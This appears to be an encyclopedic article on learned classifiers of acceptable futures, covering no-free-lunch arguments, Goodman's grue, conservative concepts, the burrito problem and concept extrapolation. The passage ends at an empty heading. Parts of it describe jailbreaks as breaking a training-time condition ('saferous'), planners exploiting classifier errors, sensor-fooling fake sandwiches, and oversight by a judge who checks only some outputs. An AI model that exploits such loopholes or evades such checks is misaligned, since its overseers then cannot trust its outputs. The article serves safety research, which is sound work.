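# Learned classifiers of acceptable futures and how they extrapolate beyond human examples

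## What a classifier of acceptable futures is, and why examples do not settle it

A classifier of acceptable futures is a learned function that takes a description of an outcome, or of a course of events, and accepts or rejects it. People label some futures as acceptable or unacceptable, and a training procedure finds a function that reproduces those labels. The function then classifies futures that nobody has labelled. A "future" can be the state of a board game three moves ahead, the path a robot would take across a room, the next paragraph of a story, or the condition of a whole world.

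Interest in such classifiers comes largely from AI safety research. A system that plans has to compare outcomes, some of which have never happened, and nobody has written a rule that separates the good ones from the bad. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. It argues that statistics on past cases will not solve it, because much of what people value depends on personal context and because some outcomes, such as the use of a new technology, have no past cases. The problem gets harder as systems become more capable, because a system that can bring about more outcomes must judge more of them correctly.

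### The parts of the set-up

Most of these classifiers compute a score for each future and accept the future if its score reaches a threshold. The boundary separates the futures the classifier accepts from those it refuses. Raising the threshold shrinks the accepted region, and retraining on new labels can change its shape.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a small working example, tested on a quadcopter. A person watches a handful of a robot's runs and stops any that seem to have reached an unsafe state. A nearest-neighbour classifier then judges each new state by the labelled states closest to it. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the threshold so that the classifier catches the fraction of future errors the user has asked for. An alert switches the robot to a backup safety mode. The classifier is guaranteed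 to catch that fraction only if later runs resemble the ones the person watched, because conformal prediction assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

Systems differ in whether a person labels a future itself, an observation of it, or the action that leads to it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine training a system to put lunch in a room. A camera and a scale record various objects, and people label the readings from food as good. Suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person stand. Someone judging the future itself would reject it because the room contains no lunch, while someone judging an observation of that future would accept it, and the training labels fit both judgments. A person can also judge the action, as with AI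 researcher Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, which take the actions a human overseer would rate highly. The overseer then has to know what the action involves. Taylor and colleagues point out that a reader may approve a machine-written novel without noticing that the machine plagiarised it.

In practice, people mostly label observations. For *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), the lead author went through 1,300 recorded robot trajectories by hand and marked the frame at which each one passed from safe to failed. This took only about two and a half hours, but a failure that the camera does not show would get a safe label.

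### Two errors with different costs

A classifier can accept an unacceptable future (a false acceptance) or refuse an acceptable one (a false refusal). Taylor and colleagues illustrate both errors with a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other objects. More than one concept labels all 20,000 examples correctly. The simplest may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to produce but useless. The narrowest includes only the 10,000 screwdrivers in the examples, so a system that learned it could never make a new one.

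How far a classifier should lean toward refusal depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let a false acceptance cause a loss of *A* and a false refusal a loss of *R*, and let *p* be the probability that a given future is unacceptable. Accepting that future has an expected loss of *pA*, and refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*, so accepting is better only when *p* is below *R*/(*A* + *R*). If a false acceptance is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the classifier should accept only futures with less than one chance in a thousand of being unacceptable. A classifier that errs toward refusal in this way is conservative. It may also abstain, giving no verdict and either asking a person or falling back on a safe default.

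Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, applies the same reasoning to choosing research programmes, arguing that where failure is catastrophic, it is better to pass over a programme that would have worked than to pursue one that unexpectedly fails. Taylor and colleagues want a system that eventually makes no significant mistakes, so they consider a method that is right 95% of the time inadequate. All of this arithmetic requires a value for *p*, but it is not obvious where that value could come from for a future unlike any labelled one.

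### Counting the rules that still fit

Suppose ten yes/no features describe a world completely. There are then 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of world. A rule for acceptability classifies each kind as acceptable or unacceptable, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. If people label 200 of these kinds without error, 2^824 rules still agree with every label, which is roughly a 1 followed by 248 zeros.

Exactly half of the surviving rules accept any given kind of world that nobody has labelled. If a surviving rule accepts that world, flipping that single verdict gives another rule that fits all 200 labels but rejects the world. Each accepting rule pairs with exactly one rejecting rule in this way, so the two groups are equal in size. More labels do not change the proportion for any world still unlabelled. After 1,023 labels, two rules remain, and they differ only on the last world.

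*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that with *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* observed inputs, *k*^(*n* − *m*) functions fit the observations, and they split equally over the possible outputs at every unobserved input. This is one of the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Bowls of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds andMarked each as tasty or not, so four rules fit the results, one for each way of labeling the other two. Whatever a learner guesses for those two, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and none right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, every learner gets half its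 guesses right, the same as guessing at random.

That average treats all the rules as equally likely, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this already assumes learning is impossible. So the theorems do not show that all learners are equally good in the actual world. They do support the narrower claim that any learner that goes from data alone to a conclusion must have an inductive bias, which is a preference among rules that the data did not supply. Every extrapolation from labelled futures to unlabelled ones depends on such a bias.

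In Bayesian learning, the bias is explicit. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a candidate rule for which futures are acceptable, and gives each a starting weight. These weights are the prior. When a label arrives, hypotheses that fit it badly lose weight (if labels are never wrong, a hypothesis that contradicts one drops to zero), and the learner rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. With equal prior weights on all 2^1,024 rules, the posterior after 200 labels is equal over the 2^824 survivors, and the probability that an unlabelled world is acceptable is one half, the same as before any labelling. Suppose instead that the prior allows only rules that use a single feature. There are 20 of those, and 200 varied labels will usually leave at most one. If one survives, the learner confidently classifies all 824 unlabelled kinds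 of world. That confidence comes from the restriction as much as from the labels, and it is misplaced if the true rule uses two features.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) respond to the theorems by arguing that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the networks' success but ask what justifies relying on it, since the step from past problems to the next one is itself an induction, and the theorems' counting argument applies to that step too. Their own answer starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner whose prior favours short computer programs. The reply of Goldblum and colleagues is strong for ordinary tasks, because anyone can test an image classifier, for example, on new photographs and see whether its bias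 fits. It is weaker for unprecedented futures, because there are no new labels to test against.

In practice, training does produce different rules that fit the same examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. The models in a set did equally well on held-out data from the training source, but they behaved differently on stress tests built to resemble practical use. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for reward models, which score an AI system's responses by how much people would like them. Ten reward models trained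 on the same preference data gave substantially different scores to the same responses, and a constant offset between the models did not explain the differences.

### "Saferous" and "grue"

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example of two rules that no training label can separate. They define "saferous" to mean "safe while *E*, dangerous otherwise", where *E* is any condition that holds throughout training and stops holding afterwards. *E* might be that requests arrive in English, or that the year is before 2027. Every safe training example is also saferous, so the data support the claim that a system has learned to be saferous just as well as the claim that it has learned to be safe. Once *E* fails, the two rules require opposite behavior. They add that most jailbreaks, the prompts that get language models to ignore their safety training, amount to finding such a condition and breaking it.

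The word is modelled on "grue", which the American philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced in the 1950s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and every one is also grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that the first emerald examined after *t* will be green and the prediction that it will be grue, which means blue.

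Goodman argued that "grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words the speaker starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are formally symmetrical. Goodman concluded that people project "green" rather than "grue" onto new cases because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that they have projected it far more often in the past. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects the puzzle with inputs built to fool classifiers, notes that this conclusion is pessimistic because entrenchment may reflect an accident of history. Philosophers still offer other answers, including the one in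 *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025).

Entrenchment gives people a reason to prefer "safe" to "saferous". Whether it helps a classifier depends on how the classifier learns. A network trained on a lot of human writing may pick up some of the history of human concepts, but a nearest-neighbour rule over quadcopter states has no access to that history.

### Four ways for a future to be new

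Machine-learning researchers discuss these failures as distribution shift, a difference between the examples a classifier learned from and the cases it is used on. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs change: a classifier is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines concept shift as a change in the correct labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same. For agents that act, Wibowo's *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the component that changed from the resulting differences in the data. The kind of novelty also matters for a classifier of futures, because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

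Examples may not settle how to judge familiar features in new combinations. Parents might tell a babysitter that baths are fine and that the hairdryer is fine, but neither remark covers using the hairdryer in the bath. In a well-known parable retold by Taylor and colleagues, a network is trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but it learns to detect brightness because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day combines two familiar features that never appeared together in training. Asking a person to label that one picture would expose the mistake.

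If a feature never varied in the examples, a rule that depends on it and a rule that ignores it can fit the labels equally well, however many labels there are. Someone who learned to drive only in Britain has never seen traffic keep to the right, so their instructor's corrections never depended on which side traffic keeps to. If one of the ten features was "yes" in every labelled world, then none of the 512 kinds of world where it is "no", out of 1,024 in total, has been labelled. The condition *E* in "saferous" is such a feature.

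Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested new combinations and unseen feature values, separately and together, in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. In their simplest images, a model might see only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts in training, or no blue images at all. Across 26 methods and more than 100,000 trained models, combined shifts usually reduced performance more than single ones, although the hardest shift in a mixture tended to dominate. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, which is encouraging. But Jeon and colleagues built these shifts from attributes already recorded in the datasets and did not search for images that the models would get wrong.

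**Features absent from the system's description of the world.** A classifier must give two futures the same verdict if it describes them identically, just as a person choosing a flat from photographs cannot take account of street noise. More labels on those descriptions cannot help it distinguish the two futures. In the example above, an eleventh yes/no fact would split each of the 1,024 kinds of world into two that the classifier cannot tell apart. Being Bayesian does not solve this by itself because, as Taylor and colleagues observe of the tanks, a learner can be uncertain about whether light levels matter only if it has a variable for that. When the missing feature changes, the correct labels change, but the recorded inputs may look the same as before.

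**Candidates chosen because the classifier accepts them.** Spammers rewrite their messages until they get through the filter, so the filter's mistakes fill the inbox even if they were rare in ordinary mail. A planner that searches for high-scoring futures also selects for the classifier's mistakes, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one future in a million. A person who checks a thousand of its decisions at random will probably find no errors. A search through a billion candidates will include about a thousand false acceptances, and if some of those have the highest scores, the search will return one. Selection pressure is how strongly a search favors high scores. A strong search also tends to produce the other kinds of novelty, because it can combine features in ways nobody has tried, push a feature far outside its usual range, and settle on futures whose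 faults the description leaves out.

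## Drawing a narrow boundary around approved examples: the burrito problem

Labels leave open how a classifier should treat new futures, so a designer has to choose an inductive bias, and can look for one whose mistakes do little harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a bias in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI safety. The learner looks for a simple rule that also accepts as few things as possible, which Yudkowsky calls a conservative concept.

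Suppose someone tells a learner that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a set, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits every example, but it also accepts −1 and 9^999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is still simple and accepts only nine numbers. "Primes from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and accepts seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts the fewest, but a learner that adopted it could never accept anything new.

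The burrito problem is to get a powerful AI system to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose people show the system five burritos and five objects that aren't burritos. The simplest rule that separates the two groups might allow anything made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, including botulinum toxin, because none of the five rejected objects contained the toxin. If people add a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin to the rejected examples, the system may learn to avoid that toxin but not ricin. If they also add one poisoned with ricin, the system may still allow radioactive iodine-131, so they would have to think of every poison in advance.

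Yudkowsky hopes that a conservative concept would shift some of this work to the approved examples. None of the five burritos contains poison, even of a kind nobody has thought of, and a narrow rule should stay close to what they have in common. The rule must still allow a sixth burrito that differs from the other five in its exact molecules. Most of its errors should then be false refusals. If all five burritos contain beans, for example, the system might refuse to make one without beans.

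It is less clear how narrow the rule should be. Taylor and colleagues, who want the same kind of rule for screwdrivers, are unsure whether concepts that are neither the simplest nor the smallest possible form a natural kind.

### Causes and plans

Two burritos can look identical in a photograph even if only one is poisonous, so a narrow boundary around photographs of burritos can still include a poisonous one. Yudkowsky therefore wants the boundary drawn around the causes of the observations, meaning the objects that the system's world model infers from its sensor data. The boundary then depends on the world model, which may have no variable for a given toxin.

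Taylor and colleagues sketch one way to get a suitable description. The system compresses each state of the world into a few features, chosen to predict what it would observe after various actions. A sandwich and a printed picture of one look the same to a fixed camera but would look different if the camera moved, so the features should separate them. The method can fail if the system feeds its sensors a complete virtual reality, since every later observation would match what a real sandwich would produce. They suggest requiring the features to change slowly, because the moment before the system enters the virtual reality is still easy to distinguish from a situation with a real sandwich.

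Conservatism can also apply to the steps of a plan. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building nanomachines to assemble a burrito, because cooking is how people usually make burritos. In another Arbital example, a system watches people move on the ground in a computer game, then has to get a box to the end of a room with a character that can fly. A conservative plan keeps the character on the ground. If an unusual step has large advantages, the system can flag it and ask the user to check it, although the user may miss what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky also doubts that a narrow boundary would be enough against a strong search for loopholes inside it.

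### Why a penalty on false acceptances is not enough

A reader of the Arbital article asked whether a conservative concept is just a simple classifier that avoids false acceptances. Yudkowsky replied that every classifier is meant to avoid them, and that the labels may be ambiguous in ways nobody knows about. Another comment formalizes the reader's idea as ordinary training that penalizes false acceptances 100 times as heavily as false refusals and prefers simple rules. That would not be enough in the number example, because "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven labelled numbers, so its penalty is zero even with the heavier weight. Training also has to penalize a rule for what it accepts beyond the labelled examples.

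*Open-Category Classification* proposes a training penalty that grows with the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to known classes. The penalty has to be added to the ordinary loss because, as a commenter on the post noticed, multiplying the two would let a classifier reduce its loss to zero by refusing everything. The share is easy to compute for a decision tree by counting the inputs that reach each of its endpoints, but there are far too many possible images to count this way. The share also depends on how the system describes its inputs. Only a tiny fraction of all possible photographs look like a burrito, but an enormous variety of arrangements of atoms would look like one, and many of them are toxic.

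### The size principle

Bayesian learning can favor narrow rules without a separate penalty on broad ones. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum assumes that the examples are random draws from the set of things the true rule accepts. A hypothesis *h* that accepts |*h*| things then gives each of those things a probability of 1/|*h*|. The likelihood of *n* independent examples is therefore 1/|*h*|^*n*, or zero if any example falls outside *h*. Among hypotheses that fit all the examples, smaller ones have higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows with each example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. For example, if the true rule were "odd numbers up to 100", four random draws would be unlikely to all fall below 20.

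The table applies the principle to 3, 5, 13 and 19. The priors are invented for illustration. The three rejected numbers make no difference here, because all four hypotheses exclude them.

| Hypothesis | Numbers accepted | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers up to 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1/6,250,000 | 0.0005 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 0.30 | 1/6,561 | 0.279 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 0.19 | 1/2,401 | 0.483 |
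| Exactly these four | 4 | 0.01 | 1/256 | 0.238 |

Each posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of the four products. The probability that a new number belongs to the set is the total posterior of the hypotheses that include it. Three hypotheses include 7, so its probability is about 0.76. Only the two "odd" hypotheses include 9, whose probability is 0.28, and only the broadest includes 21, whose probability is 0.0005.

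These results depend heavily on the prior, as the next table shows.

| Change | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.0005 |
| "Exactly these four" raised to 0.10, broadest rule cut to 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| "Exactly these four" removed, its weight given to the broadest rule | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.0007 |
| Primes cut to 0.01, odd numbers from 3 to 19 raised to 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.0007 |
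| Half the weight of odd numbers from 3 to 19 moved to odd numbers from 3 to 21 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Size principle dropped, original priors kept | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The examples count strongly against the broadest rule. If the other three rules keep their relative weights, its prior would have to exceed 0.9995 before the probability for 21 reached one half. But four examples do little to distinguish the three narrow rules, so their relative probabilities depend mostly on the prior. The low probability for 21 also depends on which rules are included, since adding one slightly wider rule raises it about two-hundredfold.

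If the learner may accept a number only when the chance of being wrong is below one in a thousand, then with the original priors it refuses every new number, even 7. It would accept 7 only if the prior for "exactly these four" were below about 3 in 100,000. Whether this system can ever make a sixth burrito therefore depends on that prior, which the examples don't determine.

Tenenbaum showed eight people numbers that fitted a hidden rule and asked them to rate how likely 30 other numbers were to fit it too. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted powers of two and rejected almost everything else. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave gradually lower ratings to numbers further from the examples. Tenenbaum's Bayesian model, which had 5,083 hypotheses, matched the ratings well (R² = 0.91). A learner that always chose the smallest hypothesis consistent with the examples matched them much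 less well (R² = 0.47), because it was too conservative when it had only one example or when no simple rule stood out. People evidently do not generalize as narrowly as possible. The experiment is weaker evidence about safety, because Tenenbaum chose hypotheses that people find natural, and the ratings measure what people expect, which may not be what is safe.

The size principle also assumes that the examples are random draws, which a trainer's examples seldom are. If the trainer shows the same four numbers again and the learner treats them as four new draws, the probability of 7 falls from 0.76 to 0.21. If the trainer repeated them only because there were no other examples to show, the learner has become more confident without any new evidence.

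### Taylor's measure of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor considers uniform random sampling too strong an assumption. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, she proposes learning a probability distribution over approved burritos, without rejected examples. A nanofactory receives files recording the exact arrangement of atoms in each training burrito. An idealised learner with unlimited computing power uses these files to estimate a distribution *b* over possible burritos. If the nanofactory could print anything, it could draw a burrito at random from *b*, and the result should closely resemble an ordinary burrito.

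The difficulty begins when the nanofactory can print only some burritos, which form a feasible set *F*. It could draw from *b* and keep only the draws that fall in *F*. But if every burrito in *F* contains hostile nanomachines, it will print a burrito that contains them. The kind of learner Taylor uses cannot rule these burritos out, because it gives every burrito a nonzero probability.

Taylor therefore measures how far the restriction departs from ordinary burritos. If *B* is a random burrito drawn from *b*, the restriction has −log₂ P(*B* is in *F*) bits of unnaturalness. For example, it has 10 bits if one ordinary burrito in 1,024 is feasible. For any other distribution *f* over burritos, the measure is the maximum of log₂(*f*(*x*)/*b*(*x*)) over all burritos *x*. If this maximum is *u* bits, *f*(*x*) is at most 2^*u* times *b*(*x*). Multiplying both sides by the cost of each burrito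 and summing shows that the expected cost under *f* is at most 2^*u* times the expected cost under *b*. This holds for any nonnegative costs, even if they are unknown.

How much protection this gives depends on how rare the burrito is and how harmful ordinary burritos are. Taylor suggests that a one-in-a-million burrito, which has about 20 bits of unnaturalness, is unlikely to be dangerous. The bound allows it a million times the average harm of ordinary burritos, so if those seriously poisoned one eater in 100 million, the bound would allow one in 100. Unnaturalness also adds up over independent draws, so 100 burritos with 2 bits each make a batch with 200 bits. Taylor particularly worries that a large batch could reveal most of *f*, which might contain a dangerous message.

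The measure can also make the system refuse too much. Every new way of cooking produces burritos that older methods were unlikely to produce, and Taylor has no clear way to tell harmless departures from dangerous ones. One reader proposed looking for burritos with low information content, given some good recipes. Taylor answered that most of the information in a burrito describes the random motion and placement of its atoms, so the search would favor small, cold, crystalline burritos.

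### The radioactive burrito

Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, describes a case in which the measure favors the wrong burrito. Cosmic rays from a distant gamma-ray burst have raised the level of carbon-14 in the food chain, so all the training burritos are slightly radioactive. By the time the system has to make its own, the radiation has faded. No ordinary burrito now matches the examples, and the unnaturalness of the feasible set is infinite. Some training burritos also contained bits of tin foil, so the system has learned to tolerate some metal. Suppose the system then gains the option of filling a burrito with nanomachines that filter out carbon-12, which restores the expected proportion of carbon-14. Adding this option makes the feasible set count as more natural.

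Taylor replied that burritos containing nanomachines should count as very unnatural, since ordinary burritos contain none. Armstrong agreed, but said the system had ruled out every normal burrito and not these, and added that a better example might have helped. Taylor's reply weakens the example. Her learner gives nothing a probability of zero, so burritos with normal carbon would remain possible, and a sensible learner should rate a small change in carbon as much less unnatural than a filling of nanomachines.

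But Armstrong's general point holds without the gamma-ray burst. Enlarging a feasible set cannot lower the probability that an ordinary burrito falls in it, so adding dangerous options cannot raise the set's unnaturalness. Suppose the learned distribution gives a probability of 2^−30 to the feasible ordinary burritos and 2^−20 to the ones with nanomachines. Adding the second group reduces the unnaturalness from 30 bits to about 20, and the system then prints burritos with nanomachines more than 99.9% of the time. The bound on expected cost still holds, but it is too loose to help. This happens because the learner wrongly treats a feature that was constant in the examples as a requirement.

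Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* has a similar difficulty with time. Its method uses the classifier's verdict on a case *x* with probability min{1, *d* × p_train(*x*)/p_test(*x*)} and otherwise abstains. Here p_train(*x*) is the probability of the case in training, p_test(*x*) is its expected probability in use, and *d* limits the expected loss from relying on the classifier. With *d* = 2, the method would use the verdict only 1% of the time on a case 200 times as probable in use as in training. If every case carries a timestamp, however, every new case is later than any training example, so the method abstains on almost everything. Someone has to specify that the date doesn't matter, which is the kind of knowledge the method was supposed to do without.

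### Whether a judge makes conservatism unnecessary

In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano (2016) says he feels hopeless about getting a system to extend the concept of a burrito as people intended. He contrasts this with a case where a burrito is defined as whatever some judging process would identify as one, given enough time, and people can actually run the process. Rewarding a system for satisfying the judge then encourages caution. If the system can learn the concept "definitely a burrito", it can earn high reward by making only those, and nobody has to design a conservative concept for it.

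Yudkowsky asked whether this assumes a judge that the system cannot tamper with and that can detect poisons its builders never knew about. Christiano answered that the plan may be practical if the judge needs only modestly more power than the system that makes the burritos, which he thinks is the more likely case. If the judge checked 1% of burritos, it could use 50 times the producer's resources on each one it checked and still use only half as much as the producer in total. But he says the biggest open problem for his approach is finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

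His argument succeeds if the judge is good enough, because new labels then replace extrapolation. It does not help with a slow poison that the judge cannot detect. Checking one burrito in a hundred gives the system an incentive to be careful but does not protect whoever eats the other ninety-nine. A narrow boundary is still useful in both cases.

### Extending the boundary again and again

A burrito maker must accept at least one new burrito and never accept a poisonous one. *Implications of automated ontology identification* examines what would follow if a method could always meet both requirements. Its main example is a vault with a diamond inside. One system learns to predict what the vault's camera will record, and a second function, the reporter, uses that system's internal computations to answer whether the diamond is still there. People can label only easy cases. The method must produce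 a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Any such "yes" is correct, so people can add that case to the labelled examples and run the method again. The new reporter correctly accepts at least one further case. A classifier that accepts whatever any of the reporters accepts still makes no false acceptances. If the method works for every starting set, nothing prevents the process from continuing until it classifies every case correctly. A few labels on easy cases would then determine how to apply the concept everywhere, including where the answer depends on what people value. One such case, from the discussion of the post, is an operation that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog cannot digest any food on Earth and starves. The same operation does no harm to a diamond.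 It is hard to see how labels on easy cases could teach a system this difference.

The post presents this as a reason to doubt that any method can meet both demands, not as a formal proof of impossibility. One commenter showed that a classifier can improve repeatedly without getting far. In the example, a classifier can judge only texts of up to 100,000 characters, and each round of improvement lets it delete one more blank space from the end of a longer text before judging it. The classifier handles new cases after each round, but never anything beyond short texts followed by blanks.

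The same commenter suggested a more direct argument. If two possible worlds have the same labels but different right answers to some new case, a method that must never wrongly say "yes" has to refuse that case in both. The reply on *Implications of automated ontology identification* objected that this reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible. But ordinary learning guarantees only a low error rate on cases like those in training. The argument applies to a guarantee of no false acceptances on new kinds of cases, which no method can provide without an assumption about which worlds are possible.

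Other commenters objected that repetition cannot create information, and the number example illustrates the problem with a learner treating its own guesses as labels. Suppose the learner accepts 7, which has a probability of 0.76, and adds it to the examples. That eliminates the hypothesis "exactly these four" and raises the probability of 11 from 0.76 to 1, although nobody has supplied a new label. Small errors also accumulate. If each extension has a 99% chance of being safe and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 extensions are all safe is only about 37%. The post's defender proposed combining reporters trained on different sensors to make each step safer, but reporters that learned from the same easy cases may make the same mistakes.

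### Recent work on positive examples and unfamiliar categories

A learner that sees only approved examples can learn fewer classes of rules than one that also sees rejected examples. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. With both kinds of examples, a learner can succeed exactly when this number is finite. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) recounts that, with approved examples alone, a learner can succeed exactly when the larger class of all finite intersections of the rules has finite VC dimension.

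A learner can find a safe temperature range from safe temperatures alone, because the intersection of two ranges is another range. But a burrito might be acceptable if some weighted sum of its salt and chilli stays below a limit, with the weights and the limit unknown. Each such rule accepts one side of a straight line. Intersecting these regions can produce shapes with any number of sides, and the class of such shapes has infinite VC dimension. So although a learner can find this simple rule from approved and rejected burritos, no learner can guarantee finding it from approved ones alone.

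That result lets the learner answer with a rule from outside the original class. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* settles the decades-old open question of when a learner can succeed if it must choose a rule from inside the class. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) notes that some classes can be learned this way only by a learner that makes random choices. For learners that don't make random choices, it proves that the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle the question of learnability. Of more practical concern, *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) observes that earlier methods with proven guarantees needed either strong assumptions about the data or a restricted class of rules.

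Related theory studies how to generate new examples, which is closer to making a sixth burrito. In a model introduced by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, an algorithm sees strings from an unknown language and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. Their algorithm keeps switching to more restrictive candidate languages. As *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains, this eventually makes the output valid but may confine it to a very narrow part of the language. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found this tension between validity and breadth unavoidable under every definition of breadth studied until then.

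Later results are more mixed. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a valid algorithm can cover half of the language, the best possible guarantee, if coverage is averaged along a fixed ordering of the strings. But for some collections of languages, every valid algorithm leaves arbitrarily large gaps when coverage is measured locally. Validity is also required only eventually, so the algorithm may produce invalid strings first, which is a serious limitation for a cook. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) mentions a variant called safe language generation, in which the algorithm must also avoid a harmful subset of the language.

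Work on image classifiers treats the problem as one of deciding what to reject. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes open-set recognition, in which a classifier must sort familiar things into known categories and reject everything else. Rejection is hard because the range of unknown things is so large. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) tested four methods that keep adjusting a classifier while it is in use. The methods had difficulty staying accurate on known categories while rejecting unknown ones, and they let some unknown images into the data they were learning from.

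Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure the wrong thing. These detectors refuse an input when the classifier is uncertain about it, or when the classifier's internal features for it lie far from those for the training examples. Neither is the same as being unfamiliar, and larger models and more data did not remove the mismatch. Such a detector might refuse a harmless wrap that looks half like a burrito and half like a spring roll, and accept a burrito full of ricin because it looks like any other burrito.

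## Two concepts that fit the same labels: smiling faces and the moved coin

In the gamma-ray example, every training burrito was slightly radioactive, so the labels did not separate being a burrito from being radioactive. A classifier with a narrow boundary requires both. Another approach is to learn a separate classifier for each property, find cases where the classifiers disagree, and ask people which property they meant. Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example, has developed this approach with Rebecca Gorman at their company, Aligned AI.

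### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong and Gorman call it model splintering when features or concepts that work in one model of the world break down in the move to a new one. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept safely from the old model to the new one. If the concept is a value, a goal or a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes for a learning agent), they call the breakdown value splintering and the remedy value extrapolation.

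In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a sealed box of gas is the sum of the masses of its parts, but in special relativity the two quantities differ. Heating the gas leaves the sum of the molecules' rest masses unchanged but makes the box very slightly heavier, because the added energy contributes to its mass. An instruction to keep the mass constant, which is clear in Newtonian mechanics, could therefore refer to either quantity in relativity.

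Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the definition of death as an example that matters for ethics and law. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together, and the heart was the easiest to check. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Medicine has since adopted a definition based on brain death, which would have to change again if doctors learned to rebuild brains. Franklin and colleagues think every concept outside mathematics is a label for a bundle of correlated features.

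Armstrong also gives a more formal version. Suppose a reward function counts red objects, and every red object in training is also a smooth cube. Once the system's model includes shape and texture, many other reward functions match the old one on every training case, such as the number of cubes, the number of smooth objects, or twice the number of cubes minus the number of red objects. The original reward has splintered if simple candidates like these give different values in situations that the new model allows. If candidates didn't have to be simple, every reward would splinter, because "red objects except this one" also fits. The definition therefore relies on the same sort of preference that rules out "grue".

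Splintering in this sense is broader than distribution shift. A classifier trained on black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat even though its model of the world has not changed. Splintering also includes cases where the model itself changes, as when a system learns relativity. Monitoring the inputs might detect the white cat, but it would not detect a change inside the learner. The experiments below all involve unfamiliar inputs like the white cat, so they test only part of the problem Armstrong and Gorman want to solve.

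In their proposed remedy, the system first generates several extrapolations that fit the labels, then chooses among them, usually with human help. Most of the published work is on the first stage.

### Smiling faces

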